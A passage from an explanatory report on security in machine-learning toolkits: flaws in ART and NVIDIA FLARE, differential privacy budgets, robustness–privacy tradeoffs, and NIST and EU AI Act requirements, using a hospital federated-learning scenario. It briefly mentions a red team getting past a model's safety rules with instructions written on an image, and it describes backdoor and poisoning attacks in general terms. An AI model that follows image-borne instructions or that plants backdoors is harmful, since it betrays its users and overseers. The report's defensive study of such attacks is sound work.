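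The other two flaws come from eval, a Python function that runs text as code. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes its use on the text that specifies the loss function and the optimizer, and NVD's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* (2026) describes its use on two command-line settings, including clip_values, the range that input values may take. eval is a quick way to turn the text "(0, 255)" into a pair of numbers, but it will also run a command entered in its place. Upgrading PyTorch doesn't help with either flaw.

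These flaws put an installation at risk only if it runs the Kubeflow component and lets people who are not fully trusted supply the component's models or settings. A developer who imports ART into a script and calls its attacks doesn't run that component, so is not exposed. Having the vulnerable code on a machine without running it doesn't create the risk either. In August 2026, Red Hat, whose OpenShift AI platform includes ART, listed four of the platform's software images as unaffected by the loss-function flaw. Three didn't contain the vulnerable code, and the fourth contained it but never ran it.

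releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for all three flaws. For the loss-function flaw, the change history in *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) shows that the score came from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, a day after publication. Red Hat scored the same flaw 8.8.

CISA and Red Hat differ on only one of the eight questions in the severity formula. Red Hat judged that an attacker needs an account, while CISA judged that they don't. Red Hat's answer fits most installations better, since an outsider would normally need some access to the pipeline to change its settings.

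No fixed version of ART appears to exist. Version 1.20.1 came out ten months before NVD published the flaws and was still the newest in June 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), a bug report last changed in July, lists no fixed version. Some automated advisories still tell users to update to a patched release.

Users can still protect themselves. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) recommends adding the weights_only setting to the loading code. Users can also replace eval with a function that accepts only plain values. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* advises letting only trusted people create or change pipelines.

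There is no public evidence that attackers have used the flaws. *CVE-2026-31230* shows that CISA recorded no exploitation of the command-line flaw, and a statistical forecast gave a 0.5% chance of observed exploitation within 30 days. The model-loading flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in May, according to OpenCVE. However, an attack inside a company's private pipeline might never become public.

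A severity score describes how much damage an attack could do, not whether one has happened. Ray, a framework for spreading computation across many machines, has a flaw with the same score of 9.8. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-48022 (GCVE-0-2023-48022)* lists exploitation of this flaw as confirmed, based on a report it assigns 70% confidence.

### How FLARE replaced pickle and still had a loading flaw

NVIDIA fixed two pickle flaws in FLARE in 2022. According to Miggo's *CVE-2022-31604*, the first was in code that loaded the credentials FLARE uses to issue certificates, and version 2.1.2 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) describes the second, which let an attacker run code over the network without an account and has a severity score of 9.8. Version 2.1.4 fixed it.

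NVIDIA also replaced pickle with its own format, the Flare Object Serializer (FOBS), for messages between the server and clients. NVIDIA's *Serialization* gives "security concerns" as the reason.

FOBS handles basic values such as numbers, text and lists. For most other kinds of object, the developer has to register a decomposer, which is code that breaks the object into basic values and rebuilds it at the other end. For example, an object with a name, a number and a time becomes a list of those three values. FOBS stops with an error if an object needs a decomposer and has none. NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* describes this as giving up convenience for security.

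The design was safer than pickle, but a FOBS message could still name the type of object to rebuild. Version 2.7.0 replaced automatic registration of decomposers with a fixed list, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*, but another part of the code still loaded any type a message named without checking it. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* states that any authenticated participant could use this to run code on the aggregation server. Version 2.7.2 accepts only types on an approved list, and developers have to add any custom types they need.

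The FOBS flaw was one of three in a bulletin NVIDIA issued on 28 April 2026, listed in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). All three affect every version before 2.7.2.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard authorisation | Network access to the dashboard, but no login | Gain privileges, read or change data, run code | 9.8 |
| FOBS messages | A participant's access | Run code on the server | 8.8 |
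| Path traversal | A low-privilege account | Read files outside the permitted folder | 6.5 |

The dashboard is a website for managing a federated project and its deployment. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) attributes the dashboard's flaw to an access check that relied on an identifier supplied by the user. A bank's website would have a comparable flaw if it showed visitors any account whose number they typed in. The dashboard is optional, so projects that don't run it avoid this flaw but not the other two.

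CISA recorded no exploitation of any of the three vulnerabilities, according to the MITRE entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) on FOBS, and *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) on path traversal. The first two assessments date from the day after the bulletin, so they don't cover any later attacks on servers that nobody has upgraded.

An administrator could easily miss how urgent the upgrade is. The release notes for 2.7.2 put the FOBS and path traversal fixes near the end of a list of almost 30 items, and they don't describe the dashboard flaw, the most severe of the three.

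### What a compromised server means for a federation

Any participant's access was enough to exploit the FOBS flaw, so every hospital's security depended on the least careful hospital in the federation. If each of ten hospitals has an independent 2% chance per year that someone steals its startup kit and poses as the hospital, the chance of at least one such theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% per year.

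Patients' records stay at the hospitals, so an attacker who controls the server doesn't get them directly. But the attacker can do anything a malicious server can, including reading unprotected updates, sending out altered models, and planting a backdoor in the final model. Robust aggregation and central noise give no protection if they run on that server, because the attacker can switch them off. Noise that a hospital adds on its own machines still works.

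The hospitals' computers might also be at risk. As clients, they use FOBS to read messages from the server, so an attacker who controlled the server might be able to exploit the same flaw against clients running an old version. NVIDIA's description mentions only attacks on the server.

Trusted hardware wouldn't solve this problem. Attestation can prove that a server is running an unmodified copy of FLARE 2.7.1, but that copy contains the flaw.

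Later changes reduce what an attacker can steal from one place. Administrators used to generate each participant's private key and send it in the startup kit. FLARE 2.8.0 lets participants create their keys and keep them on their own machines, while the administrator only approves their certificates, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*.

### Which projects still have active maintainers

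FLARE and ART both had serious flaws in 2026. NVIDIA directed FLARE users to a fixed version in its bulletin, but ART users had to fix the flaws themselves. A library with no published flaws isn't necessarily safer than either, since perhaps nobody has looked for any.

Most of the older attack libraries lost their maintainers years ago. In June 2024, Catal and Günther (2024) compared their new toolkit, *AdvSecureNet*, with six others and judged only ART to be actively maintained. AdverTorch had last received contributions in 2022, and CleverHans and Ares in 2023. Foolbox and SecML had received some changes in 2024, but Catal and Günther still counted them as unmaintained. They were promoting a competitor, but the lack of any Foolbox or CleverHans release since then supports their judgment.

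ART's releases have slowed too. It has had 67, an average of one about every five weeks according to releasealert.dev, but none in the eleven months after July 2025. People still use it widely. pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days, though that includes downloads by automated test systems. Over three months, more than a third of downloads were of versions older than 1.20.1, so even a prompt fix would take time to reach everyone.

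A library's popularity is a poor sign of whether it is maintained. CleverHans had about 6,100 stars on GitHub in 2024, more than any other library in Catal and Günther's comparison, though its last release was three years old. Developers also have practical reasons, such as speed, to choose an unmaintained library. In the same comparison, 20-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 training images took 11 minutes in ART and between three and four minutes in each of the others.

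Release dates are only a rough guide to how well a library is maintained. A small library can work for years without changes, while a particular fault can go unfixed in an active one. Opacus, for example, still had a privacy leak more than two years after a user reported a similar problem.

### How an outdated attack library distorts later evaluations

When a library's maintainers leave, errors in its attacks go unfixed. SecML's *CHANGELOG* (2021), for example, records a fix to a search method that didn't work properly when several entries of the gradient tied for the largest value. Without the fix, anyone whose model produced such ties would have kept running a faulty attack and could have reported too high a robust accuracy.

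Old attacks also become easier to beat as researchers develop defences against them. If a team tries 20 variants of a defence and keeps the one that scores best against a library's 2021 version of PGD, that variant may be more robust, or it may just be harder for that version of PGD to attack. The more variants the team tries, the more likely it is to pick one that exploits a weakness in the attack. Maintainers can add stronger attacks that reveal the mistake, but a library that is no longer updated will keep producing the same inflated score.

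An old library may also need an old version of PyTorch or TensorFlow. A developer who keeps that version to run the attacks also keeps its security flaws, including the unsafe default in torch.load. The developer can instead convert the model to a newer framework, but a small error in the conversion can change the test result.

Even good maintenance can make old evaluations harder to repeat. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, an older framework, and removed the attacks that existed only for them. A researcher who wants to recheck a defence written for TensorFlow 1 needs an earlier version of ART, which lacks any later corrections.

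Developers can check an old library by using it to attack a model whose robustness is already known. On RobustBench, the 2018 model that popularised adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 44.04% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. If the library's attack gives 55% on the same images and at the same limit, the attack is missing many adversarial examples, and the library's robustness estimates for new models are probably too high as well.

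## From a library's guarantee to a deployed system

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They combine federated learning, secure aggregation, adversarial training and DP-SGD. Each hospital applies DP-SGD with one scan as the unit of privacy.

| Protection | Attacker it addresses | Assumption it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Someone who wants a central copy of the scans | Each hospital's own computers and accounts are secure | Stolen credentials |
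| Secure aggregation | A server operator who wants one hospital's update | Enough other hospitals are honest, and all receive the same model | Altered labels at one hospital |
| DP-SGD | Anyone who studies the finished model | The code clips, samples and adds noise as the accountant assumes | Leaks from logs; repeated releases |
| Adversarial training | Someone who makes small changes to a scan's pixels | Real attacks resemble those used in training | Inputs outside the tested limits |

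All these gaps remain even if the software has no bugs. A thief with a radiologist's password can open the scans directly. If an employee relabels thousands of pneumonia scans as healthy, the resulting update is still correctly formed, and secure aggregation hides it from the rules that might have rejected it. DP-SGD limits the effect of one altered scan, but not of thousands.

Logs are easy to overlook. Developers often save the images a model gets wrong so they can look for a pattern. Here those images are patients' X-rays, and the reported ε doesn't cover the saved copies.

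Repeated releases weaken a guarantee that was sound at first. If the hospitals retrain on the same patients every three months with ε = 2 each time, simple addition gives a total of ε = 8 after one year and ε = 40 after five. A better privacy accountant gives a lower total, but the total still grows with each release. A patient's ε also rises with each extra scan, and a hospital may not know about scans held elsewhere.

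### How real attackers work

Attackers usually choose the easiest method that works. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments, through a remote-access page that had no second login step. Nothing in the table above would have stopped this breach, which exposed data on about 190 million people.

Attacks on the models themselves can be just as simple. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes fraudsters in China who beat a tax service's face recognition. They bought photographs of people, turned the photographs into video, and used modified phones to send the video to the service in place of the camera's picture. They issued fake invoices worth about $77 million.

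In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had troubled a commercial image-based detector and found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after testing more than 100 generative AI products. In one test, the team got past a model's safety rules by writing instructions on an image.

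This evidence is biased toward crude attacks, which investigators find more easily than subtle ones. If an invisible change to a scan caused a wrong diagnosis, the error would probably look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for a 2024 paper and found that researchers often assume attackers have information they could rarely get from real systems.

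*Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, 2026) analysed 495 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 9,116 bug reports and code changes from 92 GitHub projects. Developers' persistent problems included installing compatible software, keeping up with changes to the libraries' commands, checking that metrics were correct, and adding privacy mechanisms. Questions about installing TensorFlow Federated were among those that often went unresolved.

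The study covers only public discussions about popular projects, so it doesn't show how many developers use differential privacy or secure aggregation. But it does suggest that if adding a privacy mechanism breaks the hospitals' training program, a developer under pressure may switch the mechanism off and forget to switch it back on.

### Why small pixel changes may be the wrong test

Toolkits test small changes because a change nobody can see can't alter the correct diagnosis. The tester therefore knows the right answer without asking a doctor, and can run the test automatically on thousands of scans.

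An attacker doesn't have to keep changes small. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues built software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in CT scans. In a blind trial, radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged 94% of the scans with removed tumours to be healthy. The researchers also showed, with permission, that they could intercept scans on a hospital's network. Adversarial training doesn't help here, because the altered scan really does show a tumour. Digital signatures would help, because the scanner could sign each scan and the viewing software could reject any scan that had changed.

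Tabular data raises a different problem, because a small numerical change can produce an impossible record. Suppose the hospitals give the model each patient's age in whole years, number of previous admissions, and type of ward. Models usually store a category such as ward type as a set of zeros and ones, so "surgical" among three wards might be (0, 1, 0). An L-infinity attack with a limit of 0.1 could produce (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), which describes no ward. A real attacker could never enter that record, so a mistake on it is little evidence of how secure the model is. The same limit also excludes the realistic attack of changing "surgical" to "medical", which changes two values by 1.

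Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a tool that handles such data. It offers versions of common attacks that round values to whole numbers where necessary and keep exactly one active value per category. It also gives less weight to successful attacks that move a record too far. For C categorical columns, the threshold is

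T = 2C + Σ |median of each numerical column|.

Each categorical column adds 2 because switching categories changes two values. A successful attack within T counts as 1, one at 1.5T counts as 0.55, and one at 2T counts as 0.1.

As Silva and colleagues describe the weighting, its extra penalty for impossible values applies only to records already beyond T, so a small but impossible change can still count in full. Users can avoid this with the constrained attacks. The validity checks cover only how categories are stored, so they would accept a record of a four-year-old who has smoked for 20 years.

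An attacker who wants to mislead a car's camera has to change something on the road rather than individual pixels, and the change has to work at several distances and in different light. Tests can be too predictable. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that manufacturers could tune a car to recognise the standard dummies in safety tests without making it recognise pedestrians in different clothing. The hospitals could make the same mistake by tuning their model against one attack in one toolkit. They should also test it on rotated scans, poor exposures and images from a scanner that none of them used in training.

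### Differential privacy in use

In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public registry of organisations' ε values, and the privacy software company Oblivious has since set up a registry of deployments. Such a registry has to record the unit of privacy as well as ε, as these published figures show.

| Deployment | ε | Unit of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gboard next-word models (2024) | 0.994 to 13.69 | Everything one user contributes to one model |
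| US census data for drawing voting districts (2021) | 17.14 for data on people, plus 2.47 for housing | One person or one housing unit |
| Apple's emoji statistics | 4 | One submission, with at most one per day |
| Google's COVID-19 mobility reports (2020) | 2.64 | One person's activity on one day |
| VaultGemma (2025) | 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |

By simple addition, someone who sends Apple one emoji report a day for 30 days has a total ε of 120, even though Apple's figure looks much stronger than the census figure. The mobility reports reach about 79 over the same period. However, Apple adds its noise on the phone, so the protection holds even against Apple, while the Census Bureau holds everyone's exact answers and adds noise only to what it publishes.

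Gboard can protect a user's whole contribution because millions of phones take part. The ten hospitals' guarantee covers only a single scan, so a patient with several scans would get weaker protection than ε = 2.

### Do large epsilons protect anyone?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told *Wired* in 2017 that an ε much above 1 is not very reassuring. In a 2022 review of private machine learning, Alberto Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argued that developers keep their models accurate by choosing values of ε so large that the formal guarantee becomes almost meaningless. They added that ordinary methods against overfitting may protect people just as well in practice.

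Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues at Google were more permissive in their 2023 guide to private training. They called ε up to 1 a strong guarantee and ε up to 10 a reasonable one. They recommended further evidence, such as an audit, for values above 10.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different secrets in mind. Suppose a secret has M equally likely values and δ is small enough to ignore. If the guarantee covers replacing one value with another, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after studying the model is at most

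e^ε / (e^ε + M − 1).

At ε = 10, an attacker guessing whether a patient has a disease (M = 2) could be right up to 99.995% of the time. For a six-digit patient number, which has a million possible values, the limit is about 2.2%. The same ε therefore offers almost no protection for the diagnosis but still helps protect the patient number. However, if the attacker can already narrow the number to 100 possibilities, the limit rises to 99.6%.

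In 2023, Jamie Hayes, Saeed Mahloujifar and Borja Balle developed this argument for DP-SGD, showing that a developer who needs to prevent only the reconstruction of training data can add less noise than one who also needs to prevent membership inference. A large ε would be hard to defend for a model trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, because knowing that someone was in the training data would be enough to reveal their diagnosis.

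Supporters of large epsilons also point out that the limits assume an attacker who knows almost everything except the target's record. Actual attacks usually do much worse than the limits allow. This is a reasonable argument for preferring ε = 10 to no noise, because clipping and noise make known attacks harder. But the argument relies on tests of particular attacks, so the hospitals shouldn't present it to patients as a mathematical guarantee.

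### When robustness and privacy conflict

Adversarial training can make a model reveal more about its training data. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal measured this in 2019 using membership inference advantage, which is an attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Defences against adversarial examples raised the advantage to as much as 4.5 times that of an ordinary model. For example, if an attack on an ordinary model correctly flagged 30% of training images and wrongly flagged 20% of others, its advantage would be 10 percentage points, and 4.5 times that would be 45.

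Adversarial training causes this leak because it fits the model to a whole region around each training image, which gives each image more influence. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, reports that the leak grows with robustness and affects defences with and without a mathematical proof.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found a similar conflict for model inversion in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. They attacked face recognition models with full access to their internals, and counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate model's top prediction was the right person. On one network, the attack succeeded 88% of the time without a defence and 19% with the best of three defences meant to reduce the information a model stores about its training images.

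All three defences also made the models easier to fool with adversarial examples. For each percentage point of protection against reconstruction, the models lost between 0.31 and 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial changes. A linear fit explained 95% of the variation. To test whether robustness made reconstruction easier, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training so that the model learned to rely on patterns that people can't see, and successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

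This is probably because a robust model relies on features people can recognise, such as the shape of a face, so an attacker who works backwards from the model gets a recognisable picture. Attackers could still reconstruct images from models trained with more than 97% of each image's pixels hidden.

A defence against one inference attack may do nothing against a different one. In another test, a model that had memorised randomly assigned names resisted reconstruction, but an attacker could still easily tell which images it had trained on, because it gave the assigned name for 99.6% of those images and only 0.1% of others.

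Some defences may also protect privacy less than reported. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made simple changes to the attack to suit each model and recovered 1.16 to 6.59 times as many training images. The largest increases were for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. As with gradient masking, a weak attack had made these defences look better than they were. Reconstruction still closely tracked robustness after the changes, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid the conflict between privacy and robustness.

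These results apply only partly to the hospitals. In face recognition, each label is one person, so reconstructing a label reveals that person's face. The hospitals' labels are diagnoses, so reconstructing "pneumonia" would show a typical infected lung. The danger is greater for a rare diagnosis with only one or two patients.

DP-SGD limits the membership leak even with adversarial training, as long as the code computes each adversarial example from one patient's scan. Batch normalisation breaks this condition by rescaling each scan using values from the rest of the batch. One patient's scan then affects other patients' gradients, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that patient's influence. Opacus rejects models with ordinary batch normalisation for this reason, and developers usually replace it with a version that normalises each scan separately.

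Combining ten-step PGD with standard Opacus would also take roughly 13 to 18 times as long as ordinary training. The noise from DP-SGD may lower both ordinary and robust accuracy, and Franziska Boenisch and colleagues found in 2021 that private training can mask gradients. The hospitals therefore need to repeat their robustness tests on the final private model, using adaptive attacks.

### What NIST asks evaluators to check

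The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant documents in March 2025. Both are voluntary for private organisations, and neither certifies a product.

NIST SP 800-226 explains how to evaluate a claim of differential privacy. It arranges the factors in a pyramid with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The lower layers cover the correctness of the algorithm and its code, then security, access to the data and how the organisation collected it. The upper layers depend on the lower ones, so a small ε gives little protection if anyone can copy the original data. NIST SP 800-226 doesn't set one maximum ε for every use.

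An evaluator of the hospital project would first ask whether ε covers a scan or a patient, and what happens when a patient has scans at several hospitals. The evaluator would then ask who adds the noise and whom patients have to trust. Next, the evaluator would check for faults such as unsafe floating-point noise, and for side channels, which reveal information through something other than the intended output, such as a program's running time. Finally, the evaluator would check who can read the scans, the logs and the saved copies of the model.

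NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on AI systems and the known ways to mitigate them. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. For the hospitals, that means writing down separately what a dishonest employee, a server operator and an outsider with a stolen account could do. The document sets no passing score for robustness, and it warns that many published defences later failed against stronger attacks and that improving one property, such as robustness, can harm another, such as accuracy.

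### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintain it throughout the system's life, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they also need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

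The Act uses some of these terms differently from machine-learning researchers. In the Act, model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components, such as a model the hospitals download as a starting point, not a client's false update. The Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter and uses "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how researchers use the word for both deliberate and accidental causes. A good score from ART is therefore no evidence of robustness in the Act's sense, such as how well the model performs on a badly exposed X-ray.

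Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model sold to help diagnose patients usually counts as a medical device that needs independent assessment, so the later date would apply. A system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

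The rules for medical devices may change first. The industry group MedTech Europe reports that the 2026 amendment kept these devices under both the AI Act and the medical device regulations. A separate Commission proposal would move them to a part of the Act where, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, only a few of its requirements apply directly. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the medical device reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

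Running a toolkit doesn't show compliance with Article 15. Suppose the hospitals report that 70% of test scans survive AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. An assessor would still have to ask whether 70% is appropriate for detecting pneumonia, whether this attack is the one to worry about, and whether the test covered the whole system or only the model. The score also doesn't measure how well the hospitals would detect or respond to an attack. If they retrain every three months, the score may no longer apply to the model doctors are using.

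The usual way to settle such questions is a harmonised standard. A system that meets one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for the Act, on quality management. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still developing the rest. Until a standard covers robustness and cybersecurity, the hospitals can submit toolkit results as evidence but must justify the attacks, limits and scores themselves.
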